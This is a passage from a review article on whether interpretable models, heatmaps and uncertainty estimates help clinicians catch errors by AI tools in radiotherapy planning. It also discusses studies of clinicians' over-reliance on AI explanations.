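Some older contouring programs copy outlines from earlier patients' scans, which makes them easier to understand than a neural network. A physicist might trace a poor outline to a badly matched earlier scan and remove that scan from the library. But the oncologist would correct the outline the same way whichever program drew it. Heatmaps are also more useful to developers than to clinicians, because developers can use them to find faults before the software reaches the clinic. Neither an easily understood model nor a heatmap can show where an organ ends if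 its edge is invisible on the scan.

### Target volumes

Clinicians can only partly check an outline of the visible tumour against the CT, because PET, MRI, endoscopy or a physical examination may reveal tumour that the CT does not show. The larger volume drawn around the visible tumour allows for unseen spread, so no image shows where this volume should stop. Two experienced oncologists may draw it differently for the same patient.

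Barragán-Montero and colleagues expect explanations to matter more for targets than for organs, because a quick look at the scan is not enough to check a target. They suggest heatmaps, or explanations in words based on concept activation vectors. A heatmap might show, for example, that a network extended the target because of a bright lymph node on the PET scan, and the oncologist could decide whether the node is cancerous. A readable program might follow a rule such as "extend the visible tumour by 6 mm, but stop at bone", and the oncologist could judge whether the rule suits the patient.

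Explanations don't help with information that the model never received. Suppose an endoscopy shows that a tumour of the oesophagus extends 2 cm further than it appears on CT. A network that reads only the CT will probably draw the target too short, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show only which parts of the CT it used. To catch this error, the oncologist needs the endoscopy report and a list of the model's inputs. Such a list is much easier to provide than an explanation.

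### Planned dose

When a network predicts a dose distribution, planning software searches for machine settings that come as close to it as possible. The software then uses the physics of radiation in tissue to compute the dose the patient would receive from those settings. This dose may differ from the prediction, and a physicist can check it with an independent calculation, as for any other plan. Neither calculation relies on the network, so the physicist can confirm the dose even if nobody can explain the prediction.

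Some researchers have trained networks to predict the machine settings as well. Barragán-Montero and colleagues advise extreme caution about using these networks clinically. They recommend physics models wherever a fast one exists and machine learning brings no significant improvement, because learned models lack the strong guarantees of consistent performance that physics models offer.

Recalculating the dose shows what a plan will deliver, but not whether a better plan was possible. If the network predicts a mean heart dose of 20 Gy when 12 Gy was achievable, the planner may stop at 20 Gy, and the plan will still pass the dose calculation. A readable model, such as the Dutch selection tool, can help. It predicts each organ's dose mostly from the organ's overlap with the target, so a planner who sees a high prediction can check whether the overlap is real. A feature attribution might point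 to the same overlap in a network, if it is faithful. Neither method shows whether a better plan exists. To look for one, the planner has to run the optimiser again with a stricter goal, and failing to meet that goal does not prove it is impossible.

Clinicians also disagree about what needs improving in a plan. In *Parallel/Opposed*, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) debate how much human intervention automated planning should involve. Cardenas, who wants to minimise it, cites a study by Gronberg and colleagues in which three physicians reviewed plans and flagged organs whose dose they wanted to improve. In 83% of cases, only one of the three had flagged the organ. Harms, who argues for more involvement, notes that sparing the lung may matter more than usual for a patient with interstitial lung disease. Recalculating the dose would not reveal that the plan had the wrong priorities for this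 patient.

### Machine-generated prostate plans in live use

In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study, McIntosh and colleagues examined how oncologists at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto choose between plans. The hospital network, UHN, describes the design in *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). The researchers trained an algorithm on the plans of 99 earlier prostate cancer patients. For each of 100 further patients, the treating oncologist used standard criteria to compare a plan from the algorithm with one from a human planner, without knowing which was which.

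Half of the 100 patients had already finished treatment, so the oncologist's choice of plan could not affect their care. The others were about to start and would receive the plan the oncologist chose. Across both groups, oncologists judged 89% of the algorithm's plans acceptable and preferred them to the human-made plans in 72% of cases. The algorithm also shortened planning from 118 hours to 47.

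Oncologists chose the algorithm's plan for 83% of the patients who had already been treated, but for only 61% of those about to start treatment. Hospital Healthcare reports that this difference had a p-value of 0.02 and that the researchers could not fully explain it. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that when the two plans were of similar quality, oncologists seemed to go back to the one that looked more like their past plans.

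Distrust of machines is unlikely to explain the fall in preference, unless the oncologists could recognise the algorithm's plans. They could also see the full dose distribution in both testing and clinical use, so the fall was not due to a difference in what they could check. The result suggests that a hospital should not rely on a retrospective test to predict how its staff will use a model. According to Harms, several other prospective studies have found smaller falls in preference between testing and clinical use. The Toronto centre still went on to use the algorithm for most of its prostate patients. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, a company that sells planning software.

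The algorithm uses thousands of features from the scan and contours to find the most similar earlier patients, then infers a dose from their plans. It can therefore output the new patient's distance from the nearest earlier ones. Barragán-Montero and colleagues do not consider the method very interpretable, but they note that McIntosh and colleagues could use these distances to flag lower-quality dose distributions for a person to check.

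The distance can serve as a warning, but it does not explain the dose. A man whose anatomy is unlike that of all 99 earlier patients should get a large distance, which is a sign that the planner needs to look more carefully. A small distance shows only that a patient is similar in the features the algorithm compares. If those features do not reflect a man's previous pelvic radiotherapy, he may appear very similar to patients who need a quite different plan.

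### Toxicity predictions

A hospital has to use groups of patients to check a model that predicts the risk of pneumonitis. When the oncologist approves a plan, no scan or calculation can confirm that the patient's risk is 30%, and the patient's outcome will not confirm it later either. If the model predicts 30% for each of 100 patients, about 30 of them should develop pneumonitis.

Even this is a blunt test. If the true risk is exactly 30%, the expected range for the number of cases is roughly

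$$100 \times \left(0.3 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}}\right) \approx 21 \text{ to } 39$$

in 95% of such groups. A hospital that saw 36 cases could not tell whether the model was slightly wrong or the group was unlucky, and it would have waited months for the answer.

With a readable formula, the oncologist can catch a mistyped age or a wrong lung dose, and the planner can see which term to work on. A post hoc explanation may reveal that a network relies on something implausible, such as the scanner model. Both help clinicians check the inputs and the reasoning, but neither shows that a prediction of 30% is correct. Because clinicians have little other evidence, they may treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the prediction is correct.

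### Estimating uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can help clinicians decide which outputs need a closer look. Two common methods estimate uncertainty by producing several predictions for the same patient and measuring how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the network many times, and each run gives a slightly different output. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, often on different subsets of the patients.

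With either method, the average of the *T* predictions serves as the final output, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

If five runs predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 Gy for a voxel, the output is 20 Gy and the uncertainty is 1.4 Gy.

The spread between an ensemble's predictions mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting data from more patients does not reduce it. Errors that all the networks share may not increase the spread. For example, if every network learned from plans that gave the heart too much dose, they may agree closely on a dose that is too high.

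Contouring networks already produce a number that looks like an uncertainty estimate. For each voxel, the network computes a score *z* for every possible label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 3.5 for "heart" and 0 for "not heart" into a 97% probability of "heart". But it always divides 100% among the available labels, even if the scan is unlike anything in the training data. The 97% also comes from a single network, and another trained on the same patients might give 40% for the same voxel. Barragán-Montero and colleagues warn that voxels with a high class probability can still be very uncertain, especially in patients who differ a lot from the training set.

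Developers can start from class probabilities to estimate uncertainty if they combine several predictions and test the result against real errors. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) does this to show reviewers where an outline may need editing. Because reviewers have limited time, it measures how well the uncertainty map matches real errors within the most uncertain 5% of voxels. Rescaling the probabilities after training brought them substantially closer to the true frequency of correct labels, while the outlines stayed about as accurate. The maps matched the errors best when this rescaling was combined with predictions from several saved versions of the network.

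### How well uncertainty has tracked error in dose prediction

An uncertainty estimate is useful as a warning only if it is high where the error is high. Nguyen, Sadeghnejad Barkousaraie and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap aggregation*, tested this for dose prediction in 100 patients with head and neck cancer. They compared 24 dropout runs of one network with an ensemble of 24 networks, each trained on 160 of 200 patients. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error across voxels, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none.

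| Method | Outside the target | Inside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.47 | 0.026 |
| Ensemble | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Inside the target, the dropout estimate was almost useless for predicting error. The ensemble's estimate was better, but the ensemble took nearly 1,400 hours to train, compared with 57 for the single network. Once trained, both methods needed about 12 seconds per patient.

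The raw standard deviations were also the wrong size. Outside the target, Nguyen and colleagues had to more than double them to match the typical error. Even after this correction, the uncertainty was larger than the actual error in only about 71% of voxels, so a planner could not rely on it as an upper limit.

Later results look better. *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) reports rank correlations between uncertainty and error of 0.62 for dropout and 0.66 for an ensemble, and mostly higher values for its own method. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they measure whether voxels with higher uncertainty also tend to have higher error, and they do not separate the target from the rest of the body.

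Even with a good correlation, a planner does not know how large the error might be. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, used conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. They set aside 50 patients whose data were not used to train the networks and recorded the largest voxel error in each. To cover a new patient with 90% probability, they ranked these 50 errors from smallest to largest and took the 46th, since 0.9 × 51 rounds up to 46. The interval for each voxel is its predicted dose plus or minus that error.

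The average error of their ensemble was 2.5 Gy, but the intervals were far wider. The table shows their median width in Gy for four guarantees, each with 90% probability.

| The intervals contain the true dose in | Organs at risk | Target | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voxel of the patient | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Every voxel of the region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| At least 90% of the patient's voxels | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
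| At least 90% of the region's voxels | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |

For a predicted dose of 30 Gy, an interval 56 Gy wide might run from 2 to 58 Gy, which is useless for planning. The last guarantee gives much narrower intervals, but a tenth of the voxels can fall outside them, and clinicians can't tell which ones. In the spinal cord, where a small overdosed spot can cause serious harm, the voxels outside their intervals may be the most important ones.

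Brodeur and colleagues also tried making the intervals wider where the ensemble disagreed and narrower where it agreed. For the guarantee covering 90% of the patient's voxels, this cut the median width in the target from 17.9 to 8.6 Gy. For the guarantee covering every voxel, the same change widened the intervals in the organs at risk to 80 Gy, the whole range of possible doses. This is probably because the networks sometimes agreed closely and were still wrong, so all the intervals had to grow to cover those voxels.

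The guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the 50 used to set the intervals, so it may fail at a hospital with a different planning style. The 90% is also an average over patients, and the rate may be lower for those with unusual anatomy.

### A dry mouth model with three kinds of uncertainty

Researchers have also begun to estimate the uncertainty of side-effect predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification-Incorporated Ensemble Model for Personalized Prediction of Severe Radiotherapy-Induced Immunosuppression* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give each patient with oesophageal cancer an interval for their lowest lymphocyte count, a measure of immune function. The count suits this method because a laboratory test can show whether it falls inside the interval. The method is harder to apply to dry mouth (xerostomia) because the model predicts the chance of a yes-or-no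 outcome.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses the CT scan and the planned dose to predict dry mouth of grade 2 or worse six months after treatment for head and neck cancer. The AUC was 0.83 for 63 patients at Mount Sinai and 0.80 for 147 at Emory, in each case after training on patients from other centres. Simpler networks with the same inputs reached at most 0.72 at Mount Sinai and 0.66 at Emory.

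For each patient, the last part of the network runs 200 times with slightly different weights, and the average of the 200 probabilities is the predicted risk. The model also reports three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the 200 runs. This quantity is largest at a risk of 50% whatever the patient is like, so it mostly repeats what the oncologist can already see from the risk. It also cannot exceed 0.25, yet the paper lists values of 0.672 and 0.618 for two patients, so those numbers must come from a different formula or from an error.
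- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the standard deviation of the 200 probabilities. It adds real information. One patient had a risk of 51% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and another had a risk of 53% with a standard deviation of 32. But it covers only the last part of the network, so it may be low even if the earlier layers have misread the scan.
- **Label uncertainty** estimates the effect of errors in the recorded outcomes. It was 0.105 for all four patients whom the paper presents in detail, so it did not help to tell them apart.

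When Yang and colleagues left out the fifth of Mount Sinai patients with the most uncertain predictions, the model became more useful for the rest, by a measure that weighs correct warnings against false alarms. Much of this improvement probably came from removing predictions near 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may not extend to all patients, and the oncologist still has to make a decision for those left out.

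Yang and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the four patients. In the two with correct high-risk predictions, the bright regions largely overlapped the relevant anatomy in high-dose areas. The overlap was much smaller in the other two, who had predicted risks just over 50% and did not develop dry mouth. Yang and colleagues took the smaller overlap as a sign that the model had used the wrong regions. Four selected cases are weak evidence for that, and a patient with a 51% risk who does not develop dry mouth does not show that the prediction was wrong. They also note that the maps do not explain the uncertainty. The model does not receive the patient's salivary function before treatment, which affects the risk and which a doctor can ask about.

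### Five purposes of explanation

A 2026 review of explainable AI in radiotherapy distinguishes five purposes, which differ in who needs the explanation and what they can do with it:

- **Knowledge discovery:** a researcher looks for new relationships, such as a part of the lung that may be especially sensitive to radiation.
- **Model verification:** a developer or physicist checks whether a model relies on sensible inputs.
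- **Model improvement:** a developer uses an explanation to find a fault and correct it.
- **Clinical verification:** a clinician uses an explanation to help judge an output for one patient.
- **Clinical justification and actionability:** a clinician uses an explanation to support a decision or work out what to change.

Clinicians rarely have time to test an explanation, so they need methods that others have already tested for faithfulness. The review found that many studies favour easily understood explanations but neglect faithfulness, and that few evaluate explanations with their intended users.

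The need for clinical verification also varies by task. It is low for an organ contour, where the scan provides a better check, and high for a toxicity prediction. Actionability matters most to planners, because they can still change the dose.

### Adaptive treatment, with the patient on the couch

A patient's anatomy can change over weeks of treatment, as the tumour shrinks or the patient loses weight. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new image at a session, redraw the contours and make a new plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch. If the patient moves or the bladder fills during this time, the new plan may no longer fit.

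Clinicians can still use the scan and the physics calculation as checks, but they have much less time to do so. A 30-fraction treatment might need 30 reviews of the contours instead of one. Barragán-Montero and colleagues consider the need for a physician at every session a serious limitation. The images may also be harder for the models, because many machines take cone-beam CT scans, for which hospitals rarely have past contours to train on.

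Barragán-Montero and colleagues think uncertainty estimates are usually more suitable here than explanations, because staff have limited time to read. They propose a system that flags uncertain contours. If the uncertainty is low, treatment goes ahead with the network's unedited contours. If it is high, doctors check the contours offline, using explanations if needed.

Reviewing only the contours that the network is uncertain about would save a lot of work, but its safety depends on how often the network is confidently wrong. In dose prediction, some uncertainty estimates barely tracked the error inside the target, which is a reason for caution. Contouring networks may do better, but a hospital would need to measure this on its own images before accepting unedited contours. The networks in an ensemble trained on one kind of scan might also agree on the same wrong edge in another kind.

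Harms argues that experts must continue to oversee adaptive planning, citing safety analyses that found this oversight critical. Experts also need regular practice with the software to learn how it fails. Cardenas wants routine cases to need little manual work but still have automatic checks for outliers and final approval by clinicians. Under either approach, a person reviews the plan before treatment. A sensible compromise would be to use uncertainty to decide where the reviewer looks first, particularly near the target, where a small contouring error can change the dose substantially.

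### A tool for detecting dose errors

The delivered dose may differ from the approved plan, for example because the patient is lying slightly differently or has lost weight. Some treatment machines have a portal imager, a detector that records the beam after it passes through the patient, and software can check its images for such differences.

In *Toward a human-centric co-design methodology for AI detection*, Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues (2025) designed an interface to help medical physicists catch these errors during daily treatment. Clinical staff, researchers and a commercial company worked on it together in a five-day design sprint. The features they considered important included a measure of the AI's certainty, explanations, a way for users to give feedback, and a decision aid.

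If the software flags a difference in dose, the physicist needs to know how seriously to take the alert and what to do next. Weight loss may call for a new plan, while a positioning error may only require moving the patient. An explanation of why the software raised the alert can suggest where to look, but it does not establish which of these happened. The physicist can then check the patient's position on the day's images.

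Expert users liked the prototype, but it was a simulation. Heising and colleagues have not yet shown that physicists catch more errors with it than without it.

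## Whether readable models and explanations help people catch errors

Expert users liked the prototype for detecting dose errors, but people can like a tool without making better decisions with it. In experiments on how people use AI, trust is usually a rating on a scale, reliance is whether people follow the model's output, and accuracy is whether their final decision is right. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, so researchers can measure it only if they know which outputs are wrong.

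Measuring only accuracy can miss over-reliance. Suppose a network outlines 80 hearts well and 20 badly. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 70 of the good outlines and rejects 10 of the bad ones, making 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the doctor accepts 78 good outlines and rejects 6 bad ones, making 84 correct decisions but accepting 14 bad outlines instead of 10.

### The asthma rule

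*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula used for pneumonitis and dysphagia.

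The researchers had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment.

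The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they did not know what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers therefore used logistic regression. That model also associated asthma with lower risk, but they could fix this by changing one coefficient.

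Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352, and the asthma pattern appeared again. This time the readable model was also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.857 versus 0.846 for a random forest. Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

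Something similar could happen in radiotherapy. If planners take extra care to spare the lungs of patients with lung disease, those patients may develop less pneumonitis than expected, and a model could learn that lung disease is protective.

The asthma rule is good evidence that people can find a dangerous error by reading a model, and that a model with high measured accuracy can still contain one. But it is a case history with no comparison group. The researchers might also have noticed the pattern in a post hoc explanation of the neural network, and nobody knows how many wrong patterns they missed. This one was easy to question because it contradicted common knowledge. Also, developers found it while examining the model before anyone used it, when they could ask doctors and had no patient waiting.

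### Apartment prices and a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps users notice its mistakes when they view one prediction at a time. They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

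The model was a linear formula. Some participants saw its coefficients (a clear model), and others saw only its prediction (a black box). In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for all but one unusual apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

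In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction *m*, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If *g* is the guess and *u* the final estimate, the two main measures were

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - g|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u|$$

People with the clear two-feature model predicted the model's output most accurately. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, despite rating their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale. Following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

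The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. The two-feature formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave the best estimates.

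The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did a clear model make people worse at correcting the error on the three-bathroom apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

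Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or written down, may have added to this. People who could simulate the model well had written down a price that was too high, like the model's own. People with a black box often assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower price and stayed closer to that.

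In the fourth experiment, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, but the clear model still made them worse at correcting the error, which supports the first explanation. A one-line warning removed most of the difference. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until they ask for it.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an oncologist who knows the anatomy may notice an unusual patient more easily. The result still fits well with the asthma rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed cases where the model would fail for that reason. Participants saw the same bathroom coefficient, but it did not help them when the model failed.

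### Heatmaps from biased models

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations on clinicians, using models they had deliberately made wrong. Malcom and Smith report the results for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

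The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanation was a heatmap over the chest X-ray. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), each clinician also judged two cases without AI as a baseline.

| AI advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of about 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 percentage points |
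| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Heatmaps like this did not help clinicians recover the accuracy they lost when given a biased model's advice. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as standard models without heatmaps raised it. At those rates, advice from models would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of it came from biased ones.

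The result is discouraging because these heatmaps did point to the fault. To use one, a clinician had to recognise that the bright area was bone, realise that the model must therefore be using something other than the lungs, and discard its diagnosis. Even a faithful explanation can fail if the clinician doesn't work out what it implies. Jabbour comments that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

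The clinicians were reading case descriptions in a survey, and might take more care with a real patient. They might also have less time.

### Boxes and typical examples

Another randomised experiment, published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. In half of the design, the advice came with boxes drawn around the important parts of the image, which is a local explanation. In the other half, it came with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

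| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases | 75.7% | 70.7% |

Boxes gave higher accuracy overall, but the whole gain came from cases where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation (accuracy was 23.6% with one and 26.1% with the other). That difference could easily be chance, and with only two wrong cases per physician, the experiment had little power to detect a real difference.

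Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Yet the type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians rated the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. They seem not to have noticed the boxes' influence, so a hospital could not have discovered it by asking them.

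When the advice was correct, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI displayed high confidence, and helped the radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. The experiment compared two types of explanation but had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type was better than none.

### When explanations improved accuracy

Some experiments favour explanations over a plain black box. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy patients, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The explanations did not help these radiologists find more disease, since both groups detected 90.4% of it. The improvement must therefore have come from the healthy patients. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77%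 of them with explanations and 68% without. This is a real benefit, because false alarms can lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

An average can also hide a trade-off like the one in the heart-outline example. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who used a black box, but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

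*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The additional improvement from the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it included (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

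The format of a written explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave radiologists advice from a language model in several formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use that format every day.

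### What ratings of trust measure

Many studies ask clinicians what they think of an explanation without testing whether it improves their decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, one included only two physicians, and none was about radiotherapy.

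More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before. In one of the ten studies, Naiseh and colleagues observed 41 physicians and pharmacists using a system for chemotherapy prescriptions. The participants were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. This result could count as a success in a review based only on trust ratings.

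Clinicians' trust in an AI may depend mostly on whether its verdict matches their own. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands to 12 UK radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. The radiographers first saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and then the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, and very rarely said it would change their minds. If trust depends only on agreement, it will be high when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

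Clinicians' trust in an AI seems to depend much less on whether they agree with its reasons than on whether they agree with its diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who had made the same diagnosis as the AI trusted it only slightly more when it gave similar reasons (correlation 0.087).

### Three explanations for cancer staging

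A study in a field close to radiotherapy shows how far ratings and decisions can differ. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten UK radiologists, with an average of 14.7 years of experience, to stage lung cancer. Staging records the size of the tumour and whether it has spread to lymph nodes or other organs, which oncologists need to know before choosing a treatment.

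For each case, a radiologist chose a stage, saw a mock AI recommendation, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise the stage each time. Each radiologist had three cases, one for each type of explanation:

- **A heatmap** showed which parts of the scan had influenced the recommendation.
- **A feature plot** showed how the AI grouped cases using concepts it had supposedly learned, such as distance from the main tumour.
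- **A decision tree** showed the complete logic of the staging.

The researchers also changed one recommendation per radiologist to create a disagreement. The rest came from a consultant's real reports, so a trained model did not produce the explanations.

The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt the AI with any of the three explanations than as a black box. On a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 was the maximum, the median scores were 5 for the heatmap, 4.5 for the feature plot and 4 for the tree. But in roughly 30 cases, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. Some had already changed their minds after seeing the AI's recommendation, and staging follows fixed rules, so the explanations may have had little left to change.

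Baskerville and colleagues conclude that explanations give clinicians useful information for overseeing AI. Their evidence is mostly ratings, and their lenient test of usefulness counted any score above the lowest possible one as favourable. The ten participants are among the paper's authors.

The interviews are more informative. When the feature plot exposed a flaw in the AI's logic, such as relying on an oversimplified distance from the tumour, radiologists often blamed the explanation. They also reasonably lost confidence in the system, but a developer who collected only their ratings might have replaced the one explanation that revealed the flaw. Six radiologists preferred the heatmap, mainly because it was quick to use, although it gave little insight into why the AI had chosen a stage.

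### Why people miss the errors

People may accept an output without examining the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh's group in which some clinicians skipped explanations because reading them delayed the decision, or because they seemed redundant or too complex. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. The mere presence of an explanation may then make the output seem more reliable. Naiseh's group proposed slowing clinicians down, for example by making them confirm a decision before it takes effect.

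An explanation can also overload people who do read it. The apartment experiments are the best evidence for this, and the clinicians in these studies made similar complaints. Several of the clinicians Naiseh's group interviewed would be reluctant to use the chemotherapy tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand. Many of the staging radiologists thought the feature plot and the tree were not worth the effort, and wanted to choose the level of detail to suit the case. It is hard for designers to decide how much to show, since a short explanation may leave out the error and a long one may hide it among other details.

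Even a careful reader with plenty of time can't use an explanation that looks much the same whether the output is right or wrong. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that an explanation looks odd when the output is wrong and when it is right. If a clinician sees an odd explanation, the chance that the output is wrong is

$$\frac{w\,a}{w\,a + (1-w)\,b}$$

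Suppose one output in ten is wrong. If explanations look odd for 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, an output with an odd explanation has a 40% chance of being wrong. If explanations look odd for 30% of both wrong and right outputs, that chance stays at 10%, so an odd explanation doesn't help the clinician identify errors.

Real explanations can come close to the second case. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study disagreed with the heatmaps for abnormal X-rays 45.8% of the time, although the AI's verdict matched their consensus in 26 of 30 examinations. An odd heatmap therefore often accompanied a correct verdict, and radiographers who learned this would have good reason to ignore odd heatmaps. The 2024 chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. Its boxes were tighter when the AI displayed higher confidence, but the researchers had set that confidence at random,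 so a tight box looked convincing even though the advice was no more likely to be right.

A wrong output is especially hard to catch when its explanation is plausible. If a network labels a collapsed part of the lung as tumour, its heatmap will probably highlight that part, just as it would if the tumour were there. The heatmap shows which part of the image the network used, but not whether the network identified the tissue correctly.

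### Dose decisions in radiotherapy

Very little of this evidence comes from radiotherapy, and almost none from treatment planning. Heising (2023), in *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, surveyed 206 professionals in radiotherapy and radiology. Most already seemed to trust AI highly, though they also welcomed being able to see how it works. These results are preliminary, reported before any statistical tests. If they hold up, the usual argument that radiotherapy needs explanations to overcome distrust is weak, and over-reliance may be the greater danger. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how staff respond to a wrong output.

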